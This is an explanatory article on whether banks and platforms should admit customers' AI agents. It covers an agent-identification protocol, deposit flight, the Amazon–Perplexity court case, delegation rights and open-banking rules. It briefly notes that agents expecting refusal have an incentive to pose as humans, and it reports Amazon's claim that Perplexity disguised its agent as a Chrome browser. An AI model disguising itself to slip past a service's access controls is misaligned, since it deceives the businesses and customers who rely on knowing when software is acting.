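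1. The agent visits a company's website and finds out which services the company offers to agents.
2. It starts as a guest, which is enough to ask whether a kettle is in stock.
3. If it needs the customer's account, the customer signs in on the company's own page, or uses credentials already set up with the agent, and chooses read-only or write access.
4. The agent completes the task through the company's web pages, a software connection or the company's own AI agent, whichever the company prefers.

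In a demonstration, Muse used Poppy to deal with an AI agent at the US mortgage company Rocket and obtained a preapproval letter for a Rocket executive within moments.

Poppy would help a bank recognize the father's agent, but its planned permissions are too broad for paying his bills. Write access alone wouldn't distinguish a $94 payment to the electricity company from an $1,800 payment to a roofer. The partners may later add limits on specific actions and a way to pay without sharing card details.

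Poppy was still at an early stage in mid-November. OpenAI, Visa and 33 others had joined as design partners, and Meta and Sierra planned to publish a first specification, version 0.1. When the health data company HealthEx (2026) joined on November 13, it expected to spend the coming months adding healthcare's requirements to the protocol.

Services can admit agents without a standard, though the lack of one makes this harder. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that investor David Sacks pointed out that American Express is already an authorized connection in Muse and that users can limit or revoke the access. A standard also works only if agents use it honestly. An agent that expects to be turned away has a reason to look like a person, and its supplier may lose customers if it doesn't.

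### Deposits and other commercial interests

Many people leave money in checking accounts that pay almost no interest, and banks lend that money at higher rates. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment company Apollo Global Management, warned in September of an "agentic bank run", in which AI agents constantly look for better rates and move customers' cash to them. Pan reports that the average checking account paid about 0.1%, while some online accounts paid 3.3% to 5%. At those rates, the father would earn about $10 a year on $10,000 in checking, while an agent that moved the money could earn him $330 to $500.

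The National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year, but doesn't name its source or explain the method. Banks would pay about that much in extra interest if they had to raise the rate from 0.1% to 5% on about $1 trillion of checking deposits, or to 3.3% on about $1.5 trillion. The actual cost would depend on how many customers let agents move their money and how far banks raised their rates to keep it.

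Lohrfink argues that the effort of moving money keeps cash in low-paying accounts, and an agent would remove that effort. Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the idea of an AI-driven exodus of deposits "completely overdone", because customers can already move their money online quickly. Most customers don't do so, however. Wells Fargo is also the only bank in the table that hasn't blocked agents. This is consistent with its executives not being worried about deposits, though one bank's policy is weak evidence.

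JPMorgan Chase's Smart Cash is also ambiguous. The bank is evidently willing to let software it runs move a customer's money in search of a better return. It might trust only its own controls, or it might want to keep the business. It had previously moved to charge companies such as Plaid for the account data they pass to other apps.

Commercial motives are easier to see outside banking. Yelp, the US review site, allows agents only if their supplier pays, according to *划清界限* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A fee wouldn't remove a security risk, so Yelp's rule looks like a way to charge for access.

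No published document shows that a bank blocked agents to protect its deposits. Protecting deposits also doesn't explain why JPMorgan Chase won't let an outside agent pay a bill, since the father's electricity payment will leave his account whoever sends it. The bank could allow bill payments and still refuse transfers to savings accounts elsewhere.

### Should customers be able to choose their own agent?

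Supporters of customer-chosen agents argue that the father is already allowed to pay his bills online, so he should be able to decide who or what does it for him. After the Axios report, Sacks wrote that most of the activity it described seemed to be customers sharing their logins, which might break a bank's terms but wasn't a cyberattack. He urged banks to support agents that users direct, but to be careful about giving them full access, and he accepted read-only access as a sensible interim step.

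The banks reply that an owner's permission doesn't give him control over the agent. "We can't control it, the client can't control it," Wurster told Bloomberg. An agent can also harm people who never agreed to use it, for example if criminals hijack thousands of agents to attack a bank's systems.

A similar dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, has reached the US courts. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of accessing customers' accounts covertly. It also says Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to stop customers from using an agent that can't see Amazon's advertising.

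In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, overturned the order on August 4. It held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had broken the federal law against computer hacking, because users, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon with the agent's help. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reported that this was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms.

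Later that month, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. Even if Amazon doesn't get the temporary ban back, its lawsuit can continue in the lower court.

The August decision doesn't require banks to give agents access. It makes it harder to treat the supplier of a user-directed agent as a hacker, but the court didn't order Amazon to serve Perplexity's agent. The reasoning could even help banks in disputes over payments, because if the customer is the one using the account when his agent acts, a bank can better argue that the agent's payments are his own.

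### Who should control the account?

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, treat this as a question about property. The platform owns its computers and the customer has the right to use an account, but neither fact settles who decides whether the customer must use it in person. They call the customer's side of that decision a delegation right. It lets the customer have software act as his representative, using the powers he already has, within limits and until he withdraws permission. The software does not take over the account.

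Who controls access affects what companies are willing to build. Suppose an AI company could spend $10 million making its agent work well with one bank, and the result would be worth $16 million but useless anywhere else. If the bank controls access, it can wait until the company has spent the money, then threaten to block the agent unless the company hands over half of the $16 million. The company would be left with $8 million for work that cost $10 million. If it expects this, it won't build the agent, and the $6 million of net value is lost. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

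Giving customers complete control would solve that problem but create another. Suppose the same company could spend $1 million on security to prevent $3 million in fraud losses, but $2.5 million of those losses would fall on the bank and other people. The company would save only $500,000, so it would have little reason to spend the money.

Zhang and Xu propose a compromise called certified delegation. An agent would have to show that the account owner authorized it and can revoke its access, that others can audit its actions, and that it collects little data and doesn't overload the service. A platform couldn't refuse a certified agent merely because it was software, but could still block any other agent. Under this rule, JPMorgan Chase could keep refusing Muse when it logged in with the father's password, but would have to give a certified version of Muse access.

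Whether the customer or the platform should control an agent's access depends on the service. Customer control is more attractive when most of the value comes from the agent and the customer's work setting it up. Platform control is better when the main risks are to other people's privacy or to the system as a whole. There are strong arguments for both at a bank, because bill payment is useful but fraud can spread.

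The argument comes from a mathematical model in which the customer, the AI company and the platform invest first and then bargain over the gains. Zhang and Xu's simulations use assumed values rather than data from an actual dispute, so they can't show how much investment the banks' blocks have prevented. Certification would also shift some of the conflict between banks and AI companies to how strict the standard should be, and a very expensive test could exclude small suppliers as effectively as a ban.

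### Who is a consumer's "representative"?

US law already gives people a limited right to have someone else get their account information. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers access to electronic information about their financial products. The Act defines a consumer to include an agent, trustee or representative acting for an individual, so how widely this right applies depends heavily on who counts as a representative.

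A narrow definition might cover only people with a legal duty to put the owner's interests first, such as the daughter under her power of attorney, while a broad one could cover any company the father has authorized, including the supplier of his AI agent. The CFPB took a broad approach in October 2024, when it issued a rule requiring banks to share data with "authorized third parties" through secure connections, free of charge.

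Even the broad rule wouldn't have let an agent log in to the bank and pay a bill. It covered data, including the details a third party would need to start a payment by other means. It left responsibility for the payment to other laws, according to Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* (2026).

The rule has never taken practical effect. Bank trade groups sued the day the CFPB issued it, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing it. The April 1, 2026 deadline for the largest banks passed without consequence. The CFPB is now reconsidering who may act as a representative and whether banks may charge for access. It sent a proposal to the White House for review in August.

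By early November the bureau still hadn't issued a new rule. The White House normally has 90 days to review a proposal, and the CFPB must then publish it and take public comments before making the rule final. Unless something changed unusually quickly, the 2024 rule was still on the books but unenforceable in early December. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect banks or financial technology companies to sue over the new version, depending on what it allows banks to charge.

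### If the law settled who pays

Wurster asked who would be liable if an agent made a mistake, and Bank of America is working on rules for this with the companies that build agents. But liability can't be the only obstacle, because Chase and Citi have both written contracts that put the losses on customers, and neither seems to have lifted its block. They may doubt that courts would enforce the contracts, or worry that customers who lose money will be angry.

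Even if Congress made clear who had to refund the father, a criminal could still hijack an agent. But the rule would affect who tried to prevent hijackings. An AI company that had to repay stolen money would spend more on security, while a bank that could pass every loss to its customers would have less reason to do so.

Banks would still need a way to recognize agents. If the law made suppliers pay, a bank that saw only the father's login wouldn't know which supplier to charge, or even that an agent had acted. Changing the sign-up process would still take work, but with clear rules, the bank would know whose identity it had to check. It could also estimate its losses before building anything, which would make the expense easier to justify.

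The commercial conflict would hardly change, since an agent that moved the father's savings to a 4% account would cost his bank money even if it never made a mistake. According to the National Law Review, banks will have a financial reason to let agents in through approved connections if the new section 1033 rule allows reasonable access fees. Those fees would bring in some revenue from agents that only read data, but they might not be enough to persuade a bank to let agents move deposits.
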